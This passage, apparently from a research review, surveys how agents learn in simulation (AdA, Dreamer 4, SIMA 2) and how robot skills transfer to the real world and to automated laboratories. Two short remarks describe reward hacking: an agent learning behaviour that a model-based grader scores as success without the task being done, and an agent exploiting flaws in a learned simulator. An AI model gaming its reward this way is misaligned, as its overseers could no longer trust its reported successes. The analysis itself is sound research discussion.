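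*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the agent AdA, added rules that change from task to task. A rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The program can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects combine.

With these rules, XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Before training, Bauer and colleagues combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks, which is at most one in every 4 × 10²⁹ possible tasks. Hughes and colleagues give the size of this pool as the number of possible variants.

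AdA gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory. Training over many such tasks favours a policy that uses the early trials to find out how the task works and the later ones to collect reward. At test time the weights no longer change, so AdA has to hold everything it learns about a new task in its memory. Researchers call this approach meta-reinforcement learning because the agent learns how to learn.

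In one test task, if the wrong two objects meet, they disappear and the agent can no longer reach the goal. During the first trials, AdA tried different combinations. Once it had found the right one, it repeated that combination with less wasted movement each time. By the eighth trial it did nearly as well as a version of AdA that the researchers had trained further on the test tasks.

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. It improved on over 80 per cent of them when given more trials. They also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and human players. AdA's scores rose with practice at least as steeply as the players' scores, but the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

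AdA's failures help show the limits of its skill. One handwritten task that people could do but AdA could not required the player to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Demonstrations helped AdA on many tasks, but human demonstrations did not make up for this gap in its training tasks.

The researchers also changed the parts of the system one at a time, though with only one random starting point for each version:

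- **Curriculum.** Agents that practised on tasks drawn evenly from the pool did much worse than agents with an automatic curriculum. Prioritised replay beat a simpler filter that compared AdA's score with that of an agent which does nothing.
- **Memory.** A standard recurrent network, which squeezes its past into a single summary, could not adapt. Networks that could look back at particular earlier moments did adapt.
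- **Number of tasks.** Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more.
- **A teacher.** A large network trained from random weights did worse than a small one. It overtook the small network only after it had spent its first four billion steps partly imitating a small, already trained agent.

These experiments support Hughes and colleagues' explanation that AdA plateaued because its tasks and network were too limited. Bauer and colleagues found that enlarging the network helped less when the tasks were simple. AdA also stopped improving after about 13 trials at a task, but when the researchers allowed up to 24 trials in training and extended its memory, it kept improving for more than 30 minutes. In each case, the further gains came from people enlarging the network, the training or the memory. The curriculum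 could select from existing tasks, but it could not add a new kind of rule to XLand.

AdA also forgets everything when a task ends, including what it learned about yellow spheres, so it cannot build one finding on another as a research programme does.

### Minecraft and simulators that learn

Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools, has much longer tasks than XLand. A common test is to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and requires a series of tools. Every game begins in a randomly generated world.

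Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, was an early attempt to let a language model set the curriculum. GPT-4 proposed the next task, wrote a short program to carry it out and revised the program when it failed. Programs that worked went into a library, where later programs could call them. Hughes and colleagues describe this as an early example of self-improvement on top of a foundation model, without any change to the model's weights. But GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of human writing, including writing about Minecraft, so Voyager's good choices of task are little evidence of what an agent without that knowledge would choose.

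The Dreamer agents learn a world model and practise inside it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data or a curriculum. Every Dreamer agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, while the other algorithms got no further than an iron pickaxe. This version collected its experience by playing the real game.

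*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. Its world model, which has two billion parameters, learned from recordings how the game responds to a player's actions. The agent then practised inside the model. It was the first to obtain diamonds from recorded experience alone, and it outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data.

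The paper also reports that an agent that practised in the world model succeeded more often, and worked faster, than agents that only copied the recorded play. Of the experiments with learned simulators, this one most clearly isolates the benefit of self-generated practice. It shows that a learned model can be accurate enough to improve an agent in the real game. However, people still chose diamonds as the goal, and the agent was tested in the same game that the recordings came from.

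Other learned simulators are designed to generate varied worlds. Air Street Press reports that Google DeepMind trained the first Genie model on 200,000 hours of gameplay video from the internet, and that the model could turn a text prompt or a child's drawing into a playable world. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates three-dimensional worlds from text as the user moves through them and keeps them consistent for a few minutes. In the announcement, Google DeepMind showed that an agent could pursue goals in these worlds but did not measure how much an agent learns by practising there.

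*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, including Clune, 2025) describes an agent for virtual worlds that runs on Google's Gemini foundation model. Gemini proposes tasks and scores the agent's attempts, and the agent trains on the results. SIMA 2 learned new skills this way in an unfamiliar environment, without human demonstrations from that environment.

The loop is now almost fully automatic, but its reward is less reliable. XLand uses exact code to check whether a purple cube has appeared. When a foundation model scores the attempt instead, the agent may learn behavior that the model scores as success even though the task has not been done. In a generated world, the cube may also change or vanish, because the simulator predicts what a scene will probably look like and has no rule that objects persist. This reward is much less grounded than the one Silver and Sutton wanted.

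### Practised skills, unseen tasks and invented tasks

The claim that an agent has learned "general skills" in simulation may mean that it performs a skill it has practised, adapts to an unseen task from the same family, or invents a task nobody specified. The experiments support these three claims to very different degrees.

| System | Practised skill | Unseen task of the same family | Invented task |
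|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Walkers clear the courses they trained on | Some walkers do well on other courses | New settings for obstacles that people chose |
| AdA | Yes | Yes, within a few trials | No |
| Dreamer (2023) and Dreamer 4 | They find diamonds | New maps, but the same goal | No |
| Voyager | It reuses programs that worked | It combines them for new goals | It picks its own goals within Minecraft |
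| SIMA 2 | Yes | Yes, in games new to it | Gemini sets tasks within a given world |

AdA is the best evidence for adaptation, because the researchers excluded the test tasks from training and measured improvement from one trial to the next. But such evidence only shows adaptation within one family of tasks. Every XLand task, seen or unseen, consists of objects, places and rules of the same form, and AdA failed when a task required using objects in a way that was rare in its training. Work in a chemistry laboratory falls outside the XLand family, no matter how many tasks the family includes.

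Voyager and SIMA 2 come closest to inventing tasks. Voyager chose which tool to make and when, but the game's designers had already decided which tools exist and how to make them, and Voyager's developers had asked it for varied discoveries. Choosing from the items a game allows resembles choosing the next experiment from a textbook. None of the systems in the table introduced a new standard of success.

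### What a simulator can reveal

A simulator can still produce new knowledge, because its rules may have consequences that nobody has worked out. AlphaGo's surprising moves, for example, followed from rules that were thousands of years old. In formal mathematics, everyone may agree on the axioms and still not know whether a conjecture follows from them. These findings don't need to be checked against the physical world, because the rules in the computer are the complete rules of the subject.

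The equations for air flow are well known, but solving them in detail for a turbulent flow takes too much computation. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss neural networks that predict such flows at a coarse scale, which can be enough to estimate the lift and drag on a wing without computing every eddy. An agent that tried millions of wing shapes in such a simulator might find a good one that no engineer had considered. The design would then need testing in a wind tunnel, because a network trained on ordinary wings may be wrong about an unusual one.

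The case is different when the simulator lacks the relevant rule. Nineteenth-century astronomers could calculate the planets' orbits from Newton's laws, but Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than those laws predict. However long they had continued the calculation, it would have given the Newtonian answer. They noticed the discrepancy by observing Mercury through telescopes, and general relativity explained it in 1915. They still needed the calculation, because without it they would not have known that the observed orbit was unusual.

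AdA's behaviour can look like research because it forms something like a guess about a hidden rule, tests it and uses the answer. Bauer and colleagues compare some of its tasks to "a toy version of experimental chemistry", and Air Street Press writes that it improves "like a scientist". AdA learned a method for finding hidden facts, but the facts it found were new only to AdA, because the program that generated the task had already set the rule.

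Learned simulators complicate this picture, because nobody has to write their rules. Dreamer 4's model learned the mechanics of Minecraft from recordings. A model trained on years of laboratory records might likewise contain a regularity that no scientist had noticed, and an agent practising inside it might reveal that regularity. But such a simulator is limited by its data. If none of the records covers an enzyme near freezing, the model's prediction for that temperature is a guess, and an agent that practises there gets better at dealing with the guess, not necessarily with the real enzyme.

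### The big world hypothesis

Sutton has a more general objection to learning in simulation. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the two founders, summarises their "big world hypothesis": the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need continual updating. They call synthetic data, meaning computer-generated training data, "a big mistake".

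Continual learning can help an agent that is too small to store everything about its world. Suppose a laboratory robot can store the right settings for 100 reagents, and the laboratory uses 1,000 reagents over a year but only 100 in any one month. If the robot stopped learning at the factory, it can handle a tenth of the year's reagents. A robot with the same memory that keeps learning can replace last month's settings with this month's, and so handle nearly every reagent when it is needed. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) start from the same idea in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*. They nevertheless want better simulators for testing continual-learning algorithms.

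Faster computers may not remove the difficulty. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that must act in new settings without further training, notes that more computation also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the argument by treating the agent as part of the world it is learning about, which makes the agent smaller than its world however large its memory becomes.

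Silver, a former student of Sutton's, is taking the opposite approach at Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to have its AI learn from simulation alone. The simplest argument for this plan is that agents can practice far more in simulation. AdA's main training run for single-player tasks took 100 billion steps. Even at XLand's rate of 30 steps a second, one physical robot would need more than a century to gather as much experience.

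A second argument is that a simulator need not contain the real world's rules if it can train an agent to work out unfamiliar rules quickly. AdA gives this some support, because it often worked out the rules of its test tasks within minutes, although it had never encountered those particular rules before. The strength of that support depends on how well the agent's method works outside the family of tasks it trained on, and the tool task suggests that AdA's method did not generalize very far.

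The most optimistic argument relies on the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that large models trained on different data are converging on the same representation of reality. The 2025 thesis argues that, if so, a rich enough series of generated worlds would probably converge on the process that produces the real one, and an agent trained in them should work in reality without further practice. But models trained on people's pictures and text may agree because they share the gaps in that data, so their agreement would not show that they had captured a rule nobody has recorded.

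The big world hypothesis, that the world exceeds any simulator, is very likely true. But every useful simulator leaves things out, and this matters only if the missing details affect the task. A wing designer can ignore most eddies, and a robot can learn to pipette without a model of every molecule. Engineers who know the task can often judge in advance which details they can omit. For a scientific discovery they often can't, because an omitted detail may turn out to be the discovery. The hypothesis is therefore a stronger objection to making discoveries in simulation than to practicing known tasks there.

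Defenders of simulation can reply that agents could correct their simulators. An agent would practise in its world model, act in the real world, compare the results with the model's predictions, and retrain the model on the difference. This would have caught the error about Mercury, provided somebody had observed the planet, and it largely meets Sutton's demand for continual updating. Dreamer 4 shows that practice in a model learned from data can help an agent, but it trained the model on a fixed set of recordings and did not test repeated correction during a long scientific investigation.

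The agent can correct the model only where it has made observations. If it earns reward inside a flawed model, it may learn to exploit the flaws before anyone notices them, and it may fail to collect the observations that would expose them. Each correction also takes as long as the real observation. A simulator can run a thousand virtual years of enzyme chemistry overnight, but if the model is wrong about low temperatures, the agent still has to wait for a person or machine to cool a real sample and measure it.

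## Moving skills from simulation to physical robots

Policies usually succeed less often on a physical robot than in the simulator where they learned. Researchers call the difference the sim-to-real gap:

sim-to-real gap = success rate in simulation − success rate on the physical robot

If the pipetting arm fills the right well in 94 per cent of simulated attempts and 70 per cent of real ones, the gap is 24 percentage points. Researchers call the transfer zero-shot if the policy had no further training on the real robot.

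A small gap between simulated and real performance doesn't mean that a policy is good, since a policy that always fails in both has a gap of zero. *AffordSim* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generated simulated demonstrations of household tasks, trained five policies on them and tested each on a real arm. The best was π0.5, a pre-trained model that turns camera images into robot movements. It averaged a 25 per cent success rate over four real tasks.

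| Task | Simulation | Real robot | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a plate | 93% | 40% | 53 |
| Put a cup on a shelf | 61% | 20% | 41 |
| Pour from a scoop into a bowl | 67% | 30% | 37 |
| Hang a mug on a rack | 34% | 10% | 24 |

The gap is smallest for hanging the mug only because the policy was already bad at it in simulation. Each real-world figure comes from ten trials, and the policies in the real-world tests had trained with different backgrounds, so the gaps are approximate.

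### Errors of observation, dynamics and actuation

A simulator can differ from a real robot and its surroundings in three main ways:

- **Observation.** The real sensors return something different from the simulated ones. For example, a clear plastic tube may reflect a lamp that the simulator left out.
- **Dynamics.** Objects respond differently to the same push or pull. A real bottle cap may be stiffer than the simulated one.
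- **Actuation.** The real robot doesn't carry out a command exactly as the simulated one does. The wrist may start turning late, or stop half a degree short.

These errors are often hard to tell apart after a failure. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. If a gripper closes on nothing, the robot may have had an outdated estimate of the object's position, chosen a bad grip or moved too late. Researchers can find the cause by changing one part of the system at a time and testing each version both in simulation and on the robot.

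### Four ways to narrow the gap

Domain randomisation deals with simulator errors that engineers expect but cannot measure exactly. They list the properties the simulator may have wrong, such as friction, lighting and camera angle, and choose a range of values for each. The simulator draws new values from these ranges for every attempt. A policy that works across these ranges is more likely to work on the real robot, provided the real values lie within them.

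The best-known example is *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), in which OpenAI trained a robotic hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation. Whenever the policy did well, the training program widened the ranges from which it randomly drew properties such as the cube's size and friction, so training became harder as the policy improved. The physical hand solved the hardest scrambles in 20 per cent of attempts and easier ones in 60 per cent. The policy had learned only how to handle the cube, while a conventional algorithm decided which faces to turn.

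Li and colleagues tested which kinds of variation in training helped π0.5 put the banana on the plate. It succeeded in five of ten trials after training with varied backgrounds, lighting and object positions, but in only one of ten when the positions stayed fixed. Varying the positions over a wider area also seemed to help. π0.5 succeeded in three of ten trials after training over 10 centimetres, the range in the real test, compared with five after training over 20 centimetres and four over 30. But the wider ranges came with more demonstrations, and a difference of one or two trials may be due to chance.

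In system identification, engineers instead measure the real system and set the simulator to match it. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a room from smartphone images for a humanoid robot, using printed checkerboards to get the scale right. To calibrate the robot's camera, they recorded the robot moving its arms, marked points on the arms and hands in the video, and calculated the camera position that best explained where those points appeared. An AI agent set the masses and friction of objects and then checked, for instance, that a cabinet opened and that a released object fell. These checks could reveal a door that didn't swing, but because they ran inside the simulator, they probably wouldn't reveal a friction value that was 20 per cent too low.

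A third remedy is to train with a teacher that has privileged information, meaning facts available in the simulator but not to the real robot, such as the exact position of every object. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's movements from the images and joint angles that a real robot would have.

*SimRetract* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) used a scripted teacher of this kind to train a robot to take over a retractor, the metal instrument that holds a surgical wound open, from a surgeon's hand. The teacher planned each grasp from the retractor's exact simulated position. It produced 500 ordinary demonstrations and 1,000 in which it recovered after the researchers' program knocked the arm off course. The recoveries matter because a student's small mistakes can take it into positions that a perfect teacher never visits.

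The last remedy is co-training, which trains a policy on simulated and real data together, but it does not always help. In one test, Yang and colleagues combined 25 real demonstrations of a humanoid picking up a banana from the lower part of a table with 25 simulated ones from the upper part. The resulting policy succeeded in four of five trials in the lower part but only two of five in the upper part. A policy trained on the simulated data alone had succeeded in four of five there.

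They then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with real ones. With real images throughout, the policy succeeded in all ten trials. This suggests that the simulated movements were good enough and that the simulated images caused the problem.

Larger tests on three tasks gave a similar result. A policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded in 40 of 60 real trials, while one trained on the same simulated data plus 100 real demonstrations per task succeeded in 32. Each simulated demonstration was no more useful than a real one, since training on 100 per task led to 26 successes with simulated data and 28 with real data. Simulation helped because the researchers could generate many more demonstrations.

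### A reasoning model trained on simulated arms

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence so far that a general model can learn in simulation to control robots. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks, without any demonstrations.

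The model controls a robot in rounds:

1. It receives the camera images and the current position and orientation of each gripper.
2. It reasons in text about what to do.
3. It outputs how far each gripper should move, in centimetres, and turn, in radians.
4. A standard calculation called inverse kinematics converts the new pose into joint angles, and the robot's own controller moves the arm.
5. When the arm has come to rest, the next round begins.

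The model has no separate program for finding objects or planning grasps, and it has to detect failed movements itself. The interface is the same for every robot except for the list of parts and the written description of the robot.

The reward is 1 if the simulator registers success by the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts from the same starting state, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others:

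advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the words and movements in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

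This was a serious problem at the start, because the untrained model almost always failed. Tang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, starting with three of the four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark for a simulated one-armed robot. The model initially succeeded at these about 2 per cent of the time. The fourth group contains longer tasks, where its initial success rate was 0.4 per cent. After training on the first three groups, the model solved 39 per cent of the longer tasks without having practised them. It now succeeded often enough to learn from those tasks, so the researchers could add them to the training.

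By the end of this stage, the model's overall success rate on LIBERO had risen from 1.6 to 74.4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger general model, scored 80.6 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. In a final stage, Tang and colleagues trained their model on two tasks for a two-armed robot in another simulator, RoboDojo. The tasks were to pick up an object and to push three blocks into a row with a set square.

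They then tested three versions of the model on a real two-armed robot, a type that no version had trained on. Each version made 20 attempts to pick up objects and 10 to align blocks.

| Training | Successes in 30 real trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None on robots | 0 | 0 to 11% |
| LIBERO only | 7 | 12 to 41% |
| LIBERO, then RoboDojo | 18 | 42 to 75% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

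[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 30, the formula gives 0.589 ± 0.165, or about 42 to 75 per cent. The result is imprecise but clearly better than the untrained model's.

The interval probably understates the uncertainty about new objects, because the robot tried each object twice and the two attempts often ended the same way. It picked up the rope, the screw, the remote control and a toy turtle both times, and failed both times with the brush and with an air pump, which it knocked over.

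The version that scored 74.4 per cent on LIBERO succeeded in only 7 real trials. The version that succeeded in 18 had also practised the same two tasks in RoboDojo, though with a different robot. In RoboDojo, it succeeded 71 per cent of the time at picking up objects and 79 per cent at aligning blocks, compared with 60 per cent for each task on the real robot. The gaps of about 11 and 19 points are modest, and very uncertain because there were so few real trials.

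The skill carried over to new tasks in some tests but not in others. In simulation, the LIBERO-only model coped well with changed instructions, succeeding 57.4 per cent of the time when it had to do a new task in a familiar scene. A version of π0.5 that had learned LIBERO from demonstrations succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, because it tended to repeat the old task. However, the final model succeeded in only 21 of 540 attempts on the full RoboDojo benchmark, and 15 of those successes came from the two tasks it had practised. It never succeeded in 50 of the 54 task settings. More than two thirds of its attempts ended because it ran out of room for further text and images, so its limited memory accounts for much of this, but the skill is still far from general.

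The interface also helps explain why the transfer worked. The robot's own controller runs the motors, so actuation errors affect the model less. The arm comes to rest before each new image, so the model can correct a small mistake in the next round. But the process is slow, with each round of reasoning taking about 4.3 seconds on fast hardware, and shortening the reasoning cut the LIBERO score to 21.9 per cent. That speed is acceptable for picking up a rope but would be too slow for stopping a liquid in the middle of a pour.

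### The alkaline solution

Tang and colleagues also gave the final model a small chemistry task, which was to choose a reagent to test whether a solution was alkaline. The model chose phenolphthalein over iodine and ethanol, and the reagent turned the solution pink, as it should in an alkaline solution.

The knowledge almost certainly came from pre-training, because the simulated tasks involved moving household objects and blocks, and their reward did not depend on chemistry. Training in simulation also barely changed the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which was 89.6 per cent before and 89.7 per cent after. Tang and colleagues credit the foundation model with the knowledge and reasoning in this task. The simulation could instead contribute the ability to carry out the choice with a robot arm.

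This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate, and the researchers had to describe the robot and the task in detail. It also involved no discovery, since using phenolphthalein as an indicator is standard school chemistry. But it does show that one model can combine textbook knowledge with movements learned in simulation. For the four-step argument, that supports starting with a foundation model. The demonstration offers little support for Ineffable Intelligence's plan to learn from simulation alone, because an agent with no pre-training would have had no reason to prefer phenolphthalein.

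### A surgical retractor and an ultrasound probe

The retractor robot shows how misleading a simulated score can be. Two surgeons held a retractor in 50 positions in a model of an abdomen, and the robot tried to take it from them. It grasped the retractor in 90 per cent of trials, and in 78 per cent it also kept the wound open as before when the surgeon let go. Wang and colleagues then trained new policies, each with one part of the SimRetract system removed.

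| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the robot | Wound kept open on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Without the visual mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| Without smoothed movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Without a straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |
| Without recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |

The mask blacks out everything in the image except the retractor. Removing the mask lowered performance by 6 points in simulation and 68 on the robot, probably because the simulated test background resembled the training background, while the real one contained surgical drapes, hands and lighting that the policy had never encountered. The mask removed most of this observation error before the image reached the policy. The policy learned only from simulated demonstrations, but on the real robot it relied on a separate image model, SAM 3, to find the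 retractor.

The recovery demonstrations had little effect on how often the real robot grasped the retractor, but they more than doubled how often it kept the wound open. The success rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as success. A robot that grips the retractor and shifts it by a centimetre succeeds if the criterion is grasping, but not if it is keeping the wound open.

SimRetract could leave soft tissue out of its simulation because the surgeon had already pulled the tissue into place, and the robot only had to grasp a rigid metal retractor without moving it. The retractor's shape also mattered. The robot kept the wound open in 64 per cent of trials with an unfamiliar retractor that had similar flat sides, and in 50 per cent with one that had a round handle.

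Masking the background doesn't work for ultrasound, because the whole image is grainy grey tissue. In *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity*, Qian, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to move a probe until it showed a chosen cross-section of the body. They argue that realistic simulated images can still be useless for training if they don't change correctly as the probe moves. For example, a policy that learned in simulation that a vessel shifts left when the probe moves right will steer the wrong way if the vessel shifts right in the real images.

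Their analysis makes this precise. Let e be the probe's typical distance from the target. In simulation, a good policy shrinks the distance at every step, so that the next e is at most ρe, where ρ is less than 1. On the real robot the bound becomes:

next e ≤ (ρ + CKL)e + β

L measures how quickly the mismatch between simulated and real changes in the image grows as the probe moves further. K limits how far the probe moves for a given error, and C measures how strongly a mismatch affects the next error. β covers errors that do not depend on movement, such as image noise and a fixed bias.

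A mismatch that grows with movement can make the probe's corrections useless, whereas a fixed bias only leaves the probe slightly off target. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and β is 0.5 millimetres. With no movement-dependent mismatch, the bound on the error settles at 0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5 millimetres. If CKL is 0.1, it settles at 5 millimetres. If CKL is 0.25, the factor in front of e exceeds 1 and the bound no longer guarantees that the probe gets closer, although it still might.

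Qian and colleagues built their simulator to keep the anatomy moving correctly with the probe and to stop random speckle from flickering between images. The policy then succeeded in 390 of 400 attempts (97.5 per cent) across four target cross-sections on a real robot scanning a phantom, an artificial model of body tissue. The success rate may be a good deal lower for patients, because they breathe, move and differ from one another.

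### Choosing a policy by its simulated score

Researchers can still use a simulation that overstates success rates to choose the best policy, as long as it ranks policies in the right order. Yang and colleagues compared two policies for the humanoid on a task in which it walked to a table, picked up a banana and placed it in a basket. One policy had learned from 100 real demonstrations and the other from 100 simulated ones. The policy trained on simulated demonstrations did better in simulation, with 39 successes in 100 trials against 31, but worse on the real robot, with 7 successes in 20 against 8.

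They conclude that their simulator roughly measures difficulty but does not reliably rank policies. The caution is sensible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because one more success would have produced a tie on the real robot, and even the difference in simulation could easily be chance.

SimRetract provides a much clearer case. In simulation, the version without the mask grasped the retractor 88 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the version without recovery demonstrations. On the robot, those rates were 22 and 78 per cent. A team choosing between the two by simulated score would have picked the version that failed in most of its real trials.

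Automatic curricula rely on simulated scores, so they don't favour policies that will also work on a robot unless the simulator varies the things that differ in reality.

### Simulation files for an elevator robot

In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) used simulation differently, without training any model. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to drive a wheeled, two-armed robot to an elevator and reach for a call button. In some trials, the researchers gave the model files from a simulation of the robot, containing either the robot's exact dimensions and camera positions or a record of one successful simulated attempt, with images and movements.

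All 12 real trials ended with the gripper touching the right button. The agent took an average of 740 seconds without any files, 348 seconds with the robot's dimensions, and 371 seconds with the simulated record. Each average comes from three trials, and the times without files ranged from 432 to 980 seconds.

The record included an arm position that worked, which saved the agent a long search. It also misled the agent slightly in two of the three trials that used it. The robot first went left, apparently following the simulated route, until the agent noticed the difference in its current camera images and brought it back to the right.

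The study shows that simulation can save a capable model time on a real task. It is much weaker evidence that the simulation taught the model a skill, because the agent also reached the button every time without the files. An operator confirmed each success by watching the gripper touch the button. The button was stiff and its light was unreliable, so the researchers did not require the robot to press it. Success therefore depended mostly on position, and not on the force needed to press the button.

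### Which skills transfer

The tasks that transferred best share several features. The objects are rigid, or the robot barely disturbs any soft ones. The robot can check its progress after each small movement, and an early mistake doesn't ruin the attempt. The researchers also knew which parts of the image mattered and either removed the rest or made sure the important parts changed correctly. The ultrasound task is the clearest example, because a probe that misses the right cross-section can move again.

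Precise contact is harder. The mug must hang by its handle, so the robot has to grasp the body of the cup and then fit the handle over a hook. In Li and colleagues' simulated tests, the best policies nearly always completed the first grasp, and most of their failures came later, when they had to line one object up with another. Long sequences made this worse. When π0.5 had to stack three cubes, it completed the first pick in 93 per cent of attempts but finished the task in only 47 per cent.

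Cloth adds another difficulty, because a small difference in how a robot pulls a sleeve can change the shape of the whole garment. In the LeHome Challenge 2026, teams trained a pair of robot arms to fold clothes. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the entry that came first of 62 teams in the simulated round, with a 79.6 per cent success rate, and second in the real-world final. Between the rounds, Larchenko fine-tuned the policy on a mix of the organisers' data, simulated attempts with heavy visual variation, and new data from a person operating or correcting a real robot.

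The second-place finish is therefore evidence for co-training, not for zero-shot transfer. It also does not measure the sim-to-real gap, because the judges in the final awarded points for partly folded garments. Larchenko warns that the report is a case study without controlled comparisons, so nobody can tell how much each kind of data contributed.

### Liquids, powders and delicate contact

Laboratory work includes both kinds of task. Moving a plastic plate, lifting a tube from a rack or placing a pipette tip over a well mostly involves rigid objects and slow movements. The results with retractors and household objects suggest that a robot could learn much of this in simulation, if it can reliably locate transparent plastic with its camera.

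None of these experiments measured whether a robot delivered the right amount of liquid. AffordSim includes a pouring task, but its simulator judges success by the positions of solid objects and joints, so a policy could earn full marks for tilting the scoop correctly over the bowl no matter how much of the contents missed. For the pipetting arm, the amount delivered depends on how thick the liquid is, how fast the plunger moves and whether a droplet stays on the tip. Engineers could randomise these factors, but they would first have to simulate droplets accurately enough for the variation to be useful.

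Powders may be worse, because a powder that flows freely on a dry day can clump on a humid one. A policy might need to tap a spatula, watch how much falls and adjust the next tap within a fraction of a second. A model that waits for the arm to stop and then reasons for four seconds could do this only in tiny, separate steps. A robot must also control its force carefully to press a pipette tip onto its arm without bending the tip, or to touch a layer of living cells without tearing it. Cameras show these forces poorly, so the robot would probably need force sensors, and its simulator would have to model the forces accurately.

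Reliability matters more in a laboratory than in a single demonstration because protocols are long. If each step succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time, as the ultrasound policy did, and failures are independent, a 20-step protocol finishes without an error about 60 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, that falls to about 12 per cent. The robot can repeat a step if it notices the failure, but adding a reagent twice may ruin the sample.

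Some failures are also hard to notice. A dropped tube is obvious in the next image, but the image may look normal if a 5-microlitre droplet stays on the tip and the well receives 45 microlitres of enzyme instead of 50. The reaction will run more slowly, and an agent looking for new effects could mistake the slowdown for a new effect of the cold. Weighing the plate after each transfer would expose the error but slow the robot down.

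## Robots that run experiments

Many laboratories already use robots to handle liquids. In some, known as closed-loop or self-driving laboratories, software chooses an experiment, machines run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Whether these laboratories put the second and third steps of the argument into practice depends on which decisions the software makes and how the robots got their skills.

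An experimental cycle involves at least six decisions. For the enzyme in the earlier example, they might be:

1. Topic: find out how the enzyme behaves near freezing.
2. Hypothesis: it keeps working in the cold because part of the molecule stays flexible.
3. Design: measure its activity at five temperatures, with a common enzyme as a control.
4. Execution: mix, cool and measure the samples.
5. Interpretation: judge whether the measurements support the hypothesis.
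6. Next step: repeat the experiment, change it or drop the idea.

*Genesis* (2024), a paper from the group that built two early robot scientists, defines a robot scientist as a system that forms hypotheses, devises experiments, runs them with laboratory robotics, interprets the results and repeats the cycle. This definition includes everything on the list except choosing the topic. The table shows who made each decision in seven systems.

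| System | Topic | Hypothesis | Design | Execution | Interpretation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, yeast genes (2009) | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| A-Lab, inorganic powders (2023) | Person | Both | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| AutoDNA, DNA chemistry (2025) | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Chalmers system, yeast chemistry (2026) | Person | Machine | Machine, after a human safety check | Mostly machine | Both | Both |
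| GPT-5 at Ginkgo, protein production (2026) | Person | Machine | Machine | Mostly machine | Both | Both |
| PoLARIS, nanocrystals (2026) | Person | None needed | Machine | Machine | Both | Machine |
| AutoLabs, chemical procedures (2026) | Person | Person | Both | Machine, in two of five experiments | Person | Person |

### Adam and the A-Lab

Ross King and his colleagues built the robot Adam to study baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but had not found the genes for them. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Adam started from a logical model of yeast metabolism and searched databases for yeast genes resembling those that produce the same enzymes in other organisms. Each match was a gene that might code for the missing enzyme, and Adam tested that hypothesis by growing yeast.

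Adam assigned probabilities to rival hypotheses and revised them after each result. Suppose either gene A or gene B produces an enzyme, and the two are equally likely. An experiment then gives a result that would occur 90 per cent of the time if gene A were responsible and 30 per cent of the time if gene B were. Bayes' rule raises the probability of gene A from 50 per cent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75 per cent.

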